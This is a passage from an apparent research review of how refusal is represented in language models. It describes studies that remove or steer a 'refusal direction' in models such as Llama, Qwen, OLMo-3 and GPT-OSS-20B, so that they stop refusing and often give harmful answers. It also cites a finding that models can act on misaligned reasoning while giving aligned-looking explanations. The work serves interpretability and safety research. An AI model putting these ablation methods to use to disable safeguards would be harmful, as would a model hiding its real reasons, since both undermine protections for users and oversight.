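*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* also examined six Qwen reasoning models. Harmfulness could be detected in the models' internal activations throughout the reasoning, but the strong refusal signal appeared mostly at the start of the answer. A direction taken from the middle of a reasoning trace may therefore capture the model's recognition of harm but miss most of the refusal signal.

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) traced harm detection and refusal through the 19 layers of Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. Harm was detectable in the middle layers. The change in activations that accompanied refusal was largest in the last layers and nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, with cosines of at most 0.10.

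They then steered the model towards refusal. When they added the harm direction only once, its effect faded within about two layers. When they added it at every step of writing, the model refused 65 per cent of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4 per cent of benign ones. A random direction of equal size changed about 13 per cent of the harmful cases. The late refusal direction cleanly separated refused from answered requests, but steering with it worked in at most one trial out of five.

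A direction can therefore be an excellent marker of refusal without being an effective way to cause it. The need to steer at every step is consistent with the mechanism acting through the reasoning text. But the steering continued while the model wrote its answer, so the mechanism and the text could also be joint causes. The evidence about steering during generation comes only from Sarvam-30B, because the second model tested had no reasoning trace.

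The meaning of an ablation result depends on whether $v$ represents refusing or recognising harm. If $v$ represents the act of refusing, removing it may end the refusal in a chain, a by-product and a bypass alike, because each ends with the model writing a refusal. Removing a direction for recognising harm is a better test of whether the model needed to recognise harm to refuse.

### More than one refusal direction

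Refusal itself may also involve several directions. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by their effects instead of subtracting averages. They used optimisation to adjust a direction until adding it caused refusals and removing it stopped them while leaving answers to harmless requests nearly unchanged.

They extended the search to *cones*. A cone contains every combination of a few perpendicular directions $b_1, \ldots, b_n$ with weights that are zero or positive:

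$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \cdots + \lambda_n b_n, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0$$

In all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tried, researchers found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions controlled refusal. They tested 256 directions sampled from each cone, and the weakest became less effective as the number of dimensions grew. Removing one direction from such a cone leaves others in place.

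Perpendicular directions are not necessarily separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues observed that removing one direction at an early layer can change what later layers add along another. They therefore set a stricter condition, *representational independence*, which two directions meet if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer.

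Several directions came close to this condition and still affected refusal more than random ones did. In Gemma 2 2B, the effect grew as the researchers removed more of them together, and with four or more it was larger than the effect of removing the single difference-of-means direction. Removing several difference-of-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar increase. This is good evidence that the independent directions act on different parts of the process. But the search finds directions that *can* control refusal, and an unmodified model might barely use some of them. The researchers also optimised all the directions towards the same target responses, which may have limited how different they could be.

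*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (February 2026) obtained its directions by varying the reason for refusing. Its 11 sets of prompts included crime, hate speech, incomplete questions and requests that assumed the model had a body. Steering along different directions changed how a model refused more than how often it refused. The directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another. For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson gives a chance value of about 0.01 for unrelated directions in OLMo-3, so these directions differ but have much in common.

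Steering along the directions for requests that assumed the model had a body produced reminders that it was not human, while steering along those for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion. Steering strength explains some of the similarity in refusal rates across directions. At the strengths reported for Gemma-2-9B, the model refused at least 92 per cent of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93 per cent of the harmless ones, which left little room for the rates to differ.

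Removing directions gave less consistent results. On a combined set of prompts that Gemma had originally refused, removing any one category's direction ended at most 14 per cent of refusals, while removing a direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 categories ended 81 per cent. A direction from one category evidently misses much of what the categories share. The study also reports that removing the general safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals. This is hard to reconcile with the result on Gemma's combined set, where removing the same direction ended only 1.8 per cent of refusals.

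Cheng and colleagues offer a reason why different directions can have similar effects. They obtained refusal vectors by three methods, with cosines of 0.10 to 0.42 between them, and traced which connections in the network passed on each vector's effect. The sets of connections overlapped by about 90 per cent or more, and a set found with one vector worked for the others. The vectors all acted at the same layer, so later parts of the network may respond to something the vectors share. Wollschläger and colleagues' result is compatible with this, because they searched for directions that did not affect one another.

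### What refusal reads

A model might refuse because it has made a broad moral assessment of the request or because it has detected a narrower sign of harm. Knowing where the refusal forms is not enough to tell which. Reblitz-Richardson tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct by transplanting activations between matched requests.

The test used a moral subspace, which Reblitz-Richardson built from differences between morally loaded and neutral passages. Its directions were ranked by how much of those differences they accounted for. In simplified form, the patch takes the activation $h_A$ for one twin and moves it towards the activation $h_B$ for the other, but only within the first $k$ directions:

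$$h_A' = h_A + P_k(h_B - h_A)$$

The operator $P_k$ discards everything outside those directions. Reblitz-Richardson measured how far the patch shifted the model's later activations along the refusal direction, and divided that by the shift from copying the whole difference. This ratio, the transfer, is 1 if the $k$ directions carry everything about the twins that affects refusal, and 0 if they carry none of it. A parallel measurement used a direction that separates approving from disapproving moral judgements.

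| Moral directions patched | Transfer to refusal | Transfer to moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Patching more moral directions kept increasing the transfer to moral judgement, but the transfer to refusal levelled off after three. About three-quarters of what affected refusal therefore lay outside the moral subspace. Patching random directions had almost no effect. A single harm direction gave a transfer of 0.33, slightly more than all 16 moral directions, and Reblitz-Richardson concluded that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on harm and little other moral content.

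The conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data. If the harm direction transfers a third of the effect, about two-thirds remains unexplained. The refusal figures also come from a small sample of 42 pairs, 23 of them original and 19 added to replicate those. The 95 per cent interval for the final refusal value runs from 0.13 to 0.41. The interval for the gap between judgement and refusal includes zero, and Reblitz-Richardson estimates that resolving the gap would take about 140 pairs. The patching experiment measured shifts in internal activations, not actual refusals. On a separate set of requests with increasingly harmful aims, OLMo-3 refused only about 17 per cent of those at the most harmful level.

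Llama-3.1-8B gave a different result. At layer 12, patching the moral subspace transferred 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, while the harm direction alone transferred 0.59. Refusal in this model seems to draw on moral content broadly. A separate experiment supports this. Removing Llama's refusal direction reduced its accuracy on moral questions from 75 to 60 per cent, while removing random directions made almost no difference. For OLMo-3, the layer-12 figures were 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgement. The two models therefore differ clearly at that layer, but the gap between refusal and judgement within OLMo-3 is much smaller than in the table. Qwen2.5-7B fell between the two models, but its 19 pairs were too few for a firm conclusion.

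The same ablation may remove a fairly specific signal from OLMo-3, but in Llama it also damages moral judgement. A Llama model that stops refusing after the ablation may therefore have lost some of the understanding that its written deliberation depends on.

### Ways of removing a direction

Arditi and colleagues showed that editing a model's weights can have exactly the same effect as removing a direction $v$ from the activations at every layer and token. If no component can write along $v$, the residual stream never contains anything along $v$. The edit must therefore cover everything that writes to the stream, including the embedding, which turns input tokens into vectors.

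Editing the activations at one layer removes whatever earlier layers have written along $v$, but later layers can write along it again. Editing the weights of one layer stops that layer from writing along $v$ but leaves the earlier contributions in place. In OLMo-3, the ten attention heads that contributed most to refusal were spread over layers 11 to 16, and it took 67 heads to account for 80 per cent of the heads' refusal-specific contribution. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) followed Arditi and colleagues in adding the direction at one layer but removing it at all of them. Adding it at one layer was enough to increase refusals.

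Researchers must also decide what to put in place of the removed component. Plain ablation sets it to zero. In the example above, the harmful average $(11, 7)$ has a component of 13 along $v$ and the harmless average $(7, 4)$ has a component of 8. Zero is therefore 8 away from the harmless component, while the harmful component is only 5 away. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) warns that this kind of ablation can leave activations in a region that is meaningless for the model, and reports that it made one model, Hermes Eagle, produce nonsense. Replacing the component with the harmless average, 8 in this case, avoids the problem and makes every request look like a typical harmless one along $v$.

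A more careful method is LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, which *LEACE (2023)* introduced. It removes all linear correlation between the activations and a property while changing the activations as little as possible on average. For a property with two values, such as harmful and harmless, its formula reduces to

$$h' = h - r\,\frac{r^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{r^\top \Sigma^{-1} r}$$

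where $\mu$ is the average activation and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together. Plain ablation also subtracts a multiple of $r$, but calculates the multiple as $r^\top h / r^\top r$. As *MidSteer* (2026) proves, the two methods agree if the activations have an average of zero and their coordinates are uncorrelated with equal variances of one.

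Plain ablation and LEACE can subtract very different amounts. Suppose $r = (4, 3)$ and the two coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 100 and 4. An activation is 10 above the average on the first coordinate and equal to it on the second. Plain ablation would subtract $40/25 = 1.6$ times $r$, even if it measured from the average. LEACE subtracts only $0.4/2.41 \approx 0.17$ times $r$, because a deviation of 10 is ordinary for the first coordinate and so is only weak evidence of harmfulness. Variances in real models can be at least this uneven. Reblitz-Richardson found that a single coordinate accounted for 59 per cent of all the variance in Qwen2.5-7B's activations.

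If researchers apply either method at the layer where they computed the mean difference, the average harmful and harmless activations at that layer become equal. Linear probes trained on the averages then fail, but *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that nonlinear predictors may still recover the property. The MLPs in a transformer are nonlinear, so the model may be able to recover it too.

Reblitz-Richardson's results on OLMo-3 show how much the method of removal can matter. Editing the weights of layer 19 reduced the refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 57.5 per cent to zero. In a second experiment, removing the refusal direction from the activations after layer 16, at every token, raised refusals on 100 harmful requests from 62 to 78. The model began to refuse 33 requests that it had answered and stopped refusing 17 others. Removing each of five random directions in the same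 way changed no decisions.

The random-direction control rules out general disturbance as the cause, and the text remained coherent. The refusal direction clearly affected the decisions, but removing it did not simply switch refusal off. Zero may have lain between the component's usual values for answered and refused requests, in which case setting it to zero would push some requests towards refusal and others away from it. Replacing the component with its average on harmless requests would test this. The two edits are not perfectly comparable, because they acted at different layers and the experiments formatted the prompts differently. All 17 new answers opened by agreeing and then redirected the user, so some may have been refusals in substance.

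The activation edit raised OLMo-3's refusal rate by 16 points and changed half of its decisions on individual requests. A researcher who ran only this edit and looked only at the refusal rate might have concluded that OLMo-3's refusals did not need the direction.

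## What ablation has shown in chat models and reasoning models

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that removing one direction largely disabled refusal in 13 open chat models, with little effect on their other abilities. Researchers have since repeated the test on newer chat models and on reasoning models. Removing the direction still ends most refusals in most of these models, but it does more damage in reasoning models. Two studies have produced conflicting results for GPT-OSS-20B, the only one of these reasoning models trained with deliberative alignment.

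### Thirteen chat models

The 13 models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families and had 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues removed the chosen direction at every layer and token, then gave each model 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. The intact models refused nearly all of them. Without the direction, the models mostly stopped refusing and often gave unsafe answers.

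A model can stop refusing without complying, so the researchers scored each reply twice. They searched it for stock refusal phrases and used a separate model, Llama Guard 2, to check whether it was harmful. The two scores sometimes disagreed. When asked to prove that the Earth is flat, an edited Llama-3 70B explained that it is round, which is neither a refusal nor harmful. An edited Qwen 72B opened one reply with a stock refusal and then answered anyway.

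When choosing the direction, the researchers also rejected candidates from the last fifth of the layers, because removing a direction there might only stop the model from writing words such as "I cannot". The model could then appear to have stopped refusing when it was just phrasing its refusals differently.

One experiment on Qwen 1.8B linked the direction to refusal without editing the model. When the researchers appended a string of text that makes this model comply with harmful requests, activity along the direction dropped to about the level seen for harmless requests. A random string of the same length left it high. The experiment tested only one such compliance-inducing string, on one model.

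In a second test, Arditi and colleagues used 159 harmful requests from another benchmark, HarmBench, and used a classifier to measure how often the models carried them out. They ran the edited models with and without the default system prompt, text that a developer places before the conversation.

| Model | Harmful answers before the edit (%) | After the edit, with system prompt (%) | After the edit, without system prompt (%) |
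|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

Llama-2's default system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's describes the model only as a helpful assistant. The edited Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to 4 per cent of the requests with its system prompt and 63 per cent without it. The refusal direction was missing in both cases, so some other part of the network must have made the model follow the prompt's safety instructions.

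This resembles a bypass, except that the developer wrote the text, whereas a reasoning model would have to write the rule in its own trace. The effect also depends on the model. Giving Llama-2's system prompt to the edited Qwen models reduced harmful answers only from 79 to 75 per cent in the 7B model and from 84 to 78 per cent in the 14B model. Ablating a direction estimated with the system prompt in place might also have removed more of Llama-2's refusals.

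After the edit, the models' scores on five standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and arithmetic fell by less than 1 per cent on average. Qwen 7B had the largest drop, from 48.1 to 41.8 on school mathematics problems. On a sixth benchmark, TruthfulQA, all 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Its questions cover conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, and Arditi and colleagues suggest that the scores fell because these subjects are close to what chat models refuse to discuss.

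The experiments don't establish what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could represent harm, danger, or something with no simple name. Their result is still good evidence that refusals in these models rely on it.

### Newer chat models

In September 2026, Reblitz-Richardson reported the same kind of test on three newer chat models. On harmful requests that had not been used to find the direction, the refusal rate fell from 57.5 per cent to zero in OLMo-3-7B and from 100 per cent to zero in Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama-3.1-8B it fell only from 90 to 47.5 per cent.

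Llama's remaining refusals, which look like an exception to the 2024 finding, may reflect incomplete removal of the direction. Reblitz-Richardson changed the weights of a single layer in each model, whereas Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer. Their 13 models included Llama-3 8B, a close relative of Llama-3.1-8B, and they took its direction from almost the same depth.

Reblitz-Richardson instead relates the difference to the broader moral content that refusal draws on in Llama. That could explain why the edit also reduced Llama's accuracy on moral questions, but it explains less clearly why half the refusals remained. Removing the direction from all of Llama-3.1's layers would help decide between the explanations.

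Two other measurements suggest that Llama's refusals have a threshold. A half-strength edit left its refusal rate at 90 per cent, so the whole fall came in the second half of the edit. On borderline requests, the full edit raised compliance from 70 to 95 per cent. The remaining refusals therefore seem to be mainly of plainly harmful requests, as we would expect if the edit weakened the push towards refusal but did not eliminate it.

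The intact OLMo-3 already answered more than 40 per cent of the harmful requests, which also limits what its result can show, because its refusals may have been easy to remove. As the previous section described, removing the direction from the activations at one layer, rather than from the weights, made the same model refuse more often.

### Four reasoning models

Yamaguchi and colleagues applied the test to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Refusal takes more work to measure in a reasoning model than in a chat model. Researchers can estimate a chat model's chance of refusing from the first token of its reply, as Arditi and colleagues did to compare their candidate directions. But a reasoning model's first tokens belong to the trace, so researchers have to let it finish thinking and then judge the answer.

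The researchers collected 1,946 harmful and borderline requests from five benchmarks. For each request they generated five traces, and for each trace five answers. They scored the answers with StrongREJECT, a method in which a language model reads the request and the final answer but not the trace. The judge decides whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

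$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refusal}) \times \frac{\text{specificity} + \text{convincingness}}{2}$$

A refusal scores 0. A compliant answer rated 0.75 for specificity and 1 for convincingness scores 0.875. The judge was an unedited copy of GPT-OSS-20B, one of the four models tested. On a sample of 200 answers, its scores were distributed much like those of GPT-4o-mini, the method's usual judge.

The researchers then computed two directions for each model. For the *prompt direction*, they used the template tokens between the request and the trace, and compared requests the model consistently refused with requests it consistently answered. For the *trace direction*, they averaged over all the tokens of the trace, and compared traces that always led to refusal with traces that always led to compliance. Every request in the collection was harmful or borderline, so these contrasts separated refusal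 from harmfulness better than a comparison with everyday requests would have. The cosine between the two directions was generally low.

The researchers removed one direction at a time, at every layer and token. They counted a request as refused if its answers scored below 0.4 on average. On 487 held-out requests, refusals fell steeply in all four models:

| Model | Refused before (%) | Refused without the prompt direction (%) | Refused without the trace direction (%) |
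|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7 | 10.1 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0 | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4 | 7.0 | 3.5 |

The results were less even on 24 requests that all four intact models refused. An output that never reached a final answer counted as 0 in the average scores:

| Model | Score without the prompt direction | Score without the trace direction | Unfinished without the prompt direction (%) | Unfinished without the trace direction (%) |
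|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.29 | 0.89 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.82 | 0.71 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56 | 0.52 | 39.9 | 4.1 |

With only 24 requests, the choice of requests could shift an average by about 0.1, so the table cannot show which direction works better on GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-8B. The gap for the distilled Llama model, 0.89 against 0.29, is far too large to explain this way. A researcher who tried only the prompt direction on that model would have concluded that most of its firmest refusals did not depend on a refusal direction.

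Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that ablation is less reliable in reasoning models than in chat models. This is plausible, but they compared their results with those published by Arditi and colleagues, who used different requests and a different scoring method. Many of the edited chat models' HarmBench scores, including Qwen's 75 to 84 per cent, were no higher than the best scores in the table above. The 24 requests were also a hard test because every model had refused them. Running the same procedure on a few chat models would give a fairer comparison.

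Comparing the damage to other abilities raises a similar problem. After the researchers removed the trace direction, the reasoning models typically lost 5 to 30 per cent of their previous scores on three hard benchmarks of mathematics, science and general reasoning. The edited chat models lost very little, but they were tested on easier benchmarks that mostly need short answers. A small disturbance could do much more harm by building up over a long trace. The larger losses therefore do not show that refusal is more entangled with general ability in reasoning models, though that is one possible explanation.

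These experiments are free ablations, and the traces changed in the published examples. The intact GPT-OSS-20B wrote that a request broke its policy and that it must therefore refuse. The edited model wrote about innocent readings of the same request, such as a wish for fiction, and then answered. An edited Qwen3-8B wrote in its trace that the act was a crime, but that it would answer with warnings.

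The changed conclusions are evidence against a bypass for those requests, but they do not distinguish a chain from a by-product. The prompt direction provides cleaner evidence against a bypass because it comes from tokens before the trace, so it cannot reflect a conclusion written there. The model might still use the same direction later to process what it has written.

### Two results for GPT-OSS-20B

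Reblitz-Richardson also tried to remove refusal from GPT-OSS-20B but reached the opposite conclusion, that no single direction removes it. The end-of-prompt direction changed only 4 per cent of refusals, and the end-of-trace direction changed none. The direction averaged over the trace ended most refusals, but only by making the output incoherent, and a coherence filter excluded those cases.

The conflict matters because GPT-OSS-20B learned to reason about safety policies. If removing one direction ends its refusals, they evidently depend on something that direction encodes. If removing any single direction doesn't end them, the model may be refusing because of what it writes in its reasoning, or it may have other internal routes to refusal.

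Reblitz-Richardson does not report how many requests the test used, which layers the edit covered or how the filter defined coherence. Some explanations can still be checked against the figures from Yamaguchi and colleagues.

The coherence filter accounts for at most part of the gap. After the prompt direction was removed, 39.9 per cent of GPT-OSS-20B's outputs never finished, and some of the traces looped endlessly or turned into gibberish. The 7 per cent refusal rate largely hides this because it is based on the average score for each request. If two-fifths of the outputs for a request score 0 and the rest score 0.94, the average is 0.56 and the request counts as answered.

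The finished outputs, however, scored about 0.94 on average, since $0.562 / 0.601 \approx 0.94$. Discarding every unfinished output would still leave 60 per cent of the total, and nearly all of these would be specific and convincing answers. To get down to 4 per cent, a filter would also have to reject more than nine in ten of the finished outputs. It might reject many of them if it also examined the trace, which the StrongREJECT judge did not receive. A lenient judge could also have given high scores to poor answers.

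The results for the trace average are harder to reconcile. After Yamaguchi and colleagues removed their version of it, only 4.1 per cent of outputs were unfinished and the average score was 0.52. No output can score above 1, so at least 52 per cent must have scored above 0. Gibberish should score 0, because the judge is instructed to treat an answer with no relevant content as a refusal. The two edits seem to have affected the model quite differently, and a difference in scoring would not explain that.

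The choice of requests does not seem to explain the gap either. The average scores of 0.52 and 0.56 came from the 24 requests that every model had refused. Refusals of borderline requests are easier to turn into compliance, but these were mainly a concern for the full collection of 1,946, which included about 500 from a benchmark of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. The mix of subjects is also an unlikely cause. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, the directions for different safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for vague requests or requests beyond the model's abilities. If GPT-OSS-20B is similar, a direction estimated from one mix of harmful subjects should work fairly well on another.

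A more likely explanation is that the studies made their edits in different places. Yamaguchi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer, including from each of the model's "experts", the alternative MLPs that GPT-OSS-20B selects from for each token. Reblitz-Richardson edited one layer in the three chat models, and may have edited only one here too. If so, the remaining layers could have restored much of the signal.

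A partial edit would be especially easy to miss in GPT-OSS-20B. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026), Reblitz-Richardson's companion paper on measurement errors, describes refusal in this model as a step. The model refuses most harmful requests firmly, and only 5.6 per cent of the test items fell in the middle range where it sometimes refuses. An edit could weaken the firm refusals considerably and the model would still refuse, much as the half-strength edit left Llama's refusal rate at 90 per cent.

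An intervention that changes no refusals may only have been too weak. The paper includes an example from a different kind of intervention, in which Reblitz-Richardson replaced the model's reasoning with an argument for complying. At first, none of seven refusals changed, but in a later test with arguments of increasing strength, the strongest changed six of ten.

The layer each study took its direction from could explain the incoherent output. Yamaguchi and colleagues tried directions from many layers and kept one that ended refusals and left most outputs coherent and complete. They chose it using some of the held-out requests, which probably inflates their results a little, but hardly enough to raise them from a few per cent to more than half.

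Removing an unsuitable direction could do a great deal of damage in this model. Reblitz-Richardson found that a single coordinate accounts for about 70 per cent of the variance in GPT-OSS-20B's activations at ordinary text tokens. Earlier research, cited in the companion paper, found that removing a few such coordinates disrupts a transformer. If the average over the trace included much of that coordinate, removing the resulting direction could have broken the model's writing, whether or not the direction was related to refusal. A direction from a different layer or set of examples might have contained little of the coordinate.

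On balance, the result from Yamaguchi and colleagues deserves more weight, because they document their method in much more detail and one working direction refutes the claim that none works. The three failures show that removing those particular directions, as Reblitz-Richardson did, does not end refusal while keeping the output coherent. But Yamaguchi and colleagues did not compare their edit with removing a random direction, an important omission when 40 per cent of the outputs break down. To settle the conflict, researchers could test both studies' directions on the same requests, at one layer and at all layers, alongside random directions. They would also need to read a sample of the traces and answers themselves.

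### The models behind the evidence

All the models in these experiments have public weights. The chat models belong to the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families and have at most 72 billion parameters. Among those that Arditi and colleagues tested on HarmBench, ablation was not consistently less effective on larger models. Without a system prompt, the rate of harmful answers after ablation was 75 per cent for Qwen 7B and 79 per cent for Qwen 72B, but 80 per cent for Llama-2 7B and 63 per cent for Llama-2 70B.

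The reasoning models tested cover a narrower range of sizes, from 7 billion to 20 billion parameters. Two of the four learned to reason from traces generated by DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested no proprietary models. They warn that distilled models may have learned the form of deliberation without its full function, in which case results from them may not apply to models trained by reinforcement learning.

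The only ablation evidence here on a model trained to deliberate over safety rules therefore comes from GPT-OSS-20B. It is also the largest of the four reasoning models, so any difference between it and the others could come from its size or design instead of its training. Reblitz-Richardson proposes training one base model both with and without deliberation to study a related question, how firmly models commit to a refusal. Ablating the refusal direction in both versions would show whether learning to deliberate makes refusals depend less on that direction.

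## Separating the written reasoning from the internal activations

When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed a refusal direction from four reasoning models, the models also wrote new reasoning traces. Their answers could have changed because of the different activations, the different traces, or both. To find out which, researchers have to change the activations and the trace independently. Statisticians face the same problem with drugs, hiring and other causes that act along more than one path, and their definitions apply to refusals with almost no changes.

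### Direct and indirect effects

An *indirect effect* is the part of a cause's influence that passes through a chosen intermediate variable, and a *direct effect* is the part that does not. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013, first published in 2001) gives the example of a birth-control pill that may cause blood clots. Pregnancy also raises the risk of clots, so the pill lowers the risk indirectly by preventing pregnancies, even if it raises the risk directly. A study that measured only the total effect could find little change in risk even if both effects were large.

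For refusals, the cause is the safety mechanism and the intermediate variable is the trace. As before, $R(s, t)$ is the probability of refusal, where $s$ is 1 if the mechanism is active and 0 if it is disabled, and $t$ is the trace. $T(s)$ is the trace that the model writes in state $s$. The effects of the mechanism on refusal are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total} &= R(1, T(1)) - R(0, T(0)) \\
\text{direct} &= R(1, T(1)) - R(0, T(1)) \\
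\text{indirect} &= R(1, T(1)) - R(1, T(0))
\end{aligned}$$

Fixed-trace ablation disables the mechanism but keeps the trace that the intact model wrote, which measures the direct effect. To measure the indirect effect, researchers leave the mechanism on and supply the trace that the model writes when the mechanism is disabled.

Pearl calls these effects *natural* because the intermediate variable takes a value that the system itself would produce. For a *controlled* direct effect, the researcher chooses the value, which can change the result. Pearl imagines a drug that works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with the drug. The drug's natural direct effect is zero, because it is calculated with aspirin at its untreated level, which is zero. If a doctor gives the patient aspirin regardless of treatment, the drug works, so its controlled direct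 effect is not zero. Similarly, disabling a safety mechanism might make no difference while the trace contains a firm decision to decline, but a large difference if researchers substitute an undecided trace.

Natural effects are hard to measure in people. Researchers would need to know how much aspirin each patient would have taken under the other treatment, which generally requires testing the same patient twice under identical conditions. With a language model, researchers can easily run the same request with and without the intervention, save the trace from one run and insert it into the other.

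The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* (2021) repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and the two then attack a disease together. The drug is useless without the activated protein, so its direct effect is zero. The activated protein is useless without the drug, so the indirect effect is zero as well, yet the drug cures the disease. What is left of the total after subtracting both effects is the interaction:

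$$\text{interaction} = R(0, T(1)) + R(1, T(0)) - R(1, T(1)) - R(0, T(0))$$

*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* calls this term the mediated interaction. It is the negative of the earlier quantity $I$, where $T(1)$ is the refusing trace and $T(0)$ is the complying trace. The mediated interaction is positive when changing the activations and the trace together ends more refusals than expected from the two separate changes.

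### Steering with the trace fixed, swapped or missing

Yang and colleagues measured all four quantities on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using 100 harmful requests that the unmodified model refused. They steered the model away from refusal along a difference-of-means direction, at one layer and every token position. The model always chose its most likely next token, so each request had one outcome in each condition.

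The percentages of requests that the model answered were:

| | Original trace | Trace written under steering |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0 | 48 |
| Steering | 39 | 94 |

If we treat the steered model as the one with its mechanism disabled, the total effect is 94 percentage points. The direct effect is 39 points, the indirect effect is 48, and the interaction is $94 - 48 - 39 + 0 = 7$ points.

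The split depends somewhat on which trace the researchers hold fixed. With the steered trace, steering raises compliance from 48 to 94 per cent, a direct effect of 46 points rather than the 39 measured with the original trace. With steering on, switching to the steered trace raises compliance from 39 to 94 per cent, an indirect effect of 55 points rather than the 48 measured with steering off. Pearl proved that the total effect always equals one effect measured from the original state plus the other measured from the changed state, and here $48 + 46 = 94$ and $39 + 55 = 94$. The activations and the trace contributed similar amounts in either split.

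The interaction is too small to interpret. With 100 requests, the figures of 39 and 48 per cent each have a margin of error of about ten points. The classifier that scored the answers also missed some refusals and mislabelled 12 per cent of the compliant answers in the hand-labelled sample. The figure of 39 per cent was the best result from any layer. If the steered traces and the 94 per cent came from a different layer, the direct effect at that layer would be at most 39 points and the interaction at least 7.

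Yang and colleagues kept the words of the original trace but steered the activations at every token, including those in the trace. Some of the 39-point "direct" effect may therefore come from a change in how the model processed its own reasoning.

In another condition, the researchers left the trace out and steered the model as it answered. The model complied 70 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent when the original trace was present. They conclude that the original trace reinforces refusal and partly rebuilds the signal that steering suppresses. The figures show that the steered model refused more often with its original trace than with none. But the researchers report only the answers, and they would have to measure the signal in the activations to show that the trace rebuilds it.

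The experiment lacks a sixth condition, with neither steering nor a trace. If the unsteered model answered 30 of the 100 requests without a trace, steering would add 40 points in that setting, almost the same as the 39 it adds with the original trace. The trace would then still prevent many harmful answers, but it would not make the model more resistant to steering.

### One joint cause or a mixture

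The results rule out three of the four causal structures as a description of all 100 requests. If the structure were a chain, steering with the trace held fixed would have no effect, but it ended 39 refusals. If the trace were a by-product, swapping it would have no effect, but the swap ended 48. If the structure were a bypass, the model would have kept refusing when it wrote a new trace under steering, but it stopped refusing in 94 cases. Yang and colleagues conclude that the activations and the trace jointly maintain refusal.

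A mixture of simpler structures would produce the same totals. Suppose 39 of the 100 refusals are by-products, 48 are chains, 7 end only if both the activations and the trace change, and 6 persist under all of these changes. Steering the activations while keeping the original trace ends the 39 by-products, using the steered trace alone ends the 48 chains, and combining the two ends 94 refusals. In this scenario, 87 refusals have a single immediate cause.

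The totals also fit a scenario in which the same 39 refusals end under either change alone, another 9 end when only the trace changes, 46 end only when both change, and 6 persist even then. If every refusal that ends under one change also ends under both, then anywhere from 7 to 46 refusals could require both changes. Since each request had one outcome per condition, a list of outcomes by request would show the exact number, but Yang and colleagues report only totals.

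They also did not establish which parts of the trace mattered. In the traces they inspected, the unsteered model emphasised ethical reasons and the steered model left them out. They did not check whether this held for all the traces, or remove the ethical passages to see whether the refusals changed. Other differences might explain the result equally well. In one of the published steered traces, the model does not weigh the request at all and ends by outlining the text the user wanted. A model that receives this trace may comply simply because much of the text is already planned. Its answer would then depend on the trace, even if the original refusal had not depended on deliberation.

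The original traces also varied, and steering may have worked mainly where the written case for refusing was weak. In both published examples where steering ended a refusal despite the original trace, most of that trace was about how to carry out the request. One of the two resulting answers concludes that the user should work on defending against such attacks, though the paper presents it as an example of compliance.

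The reasons a model gives afterwards are a poor guide to what influenced it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted text into reasoning traces and found that models could act on misaligned reasoning while giving explanations that looked aligned. A trace may also carry an influence without mentioning it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) separates the direct and indirect effects of hints added to a question, and counts influence that reaches the answer through a trace that never mentions the hint. Searching traces for ethical language would therefore not show how much a refusal depended on ethical considerations.

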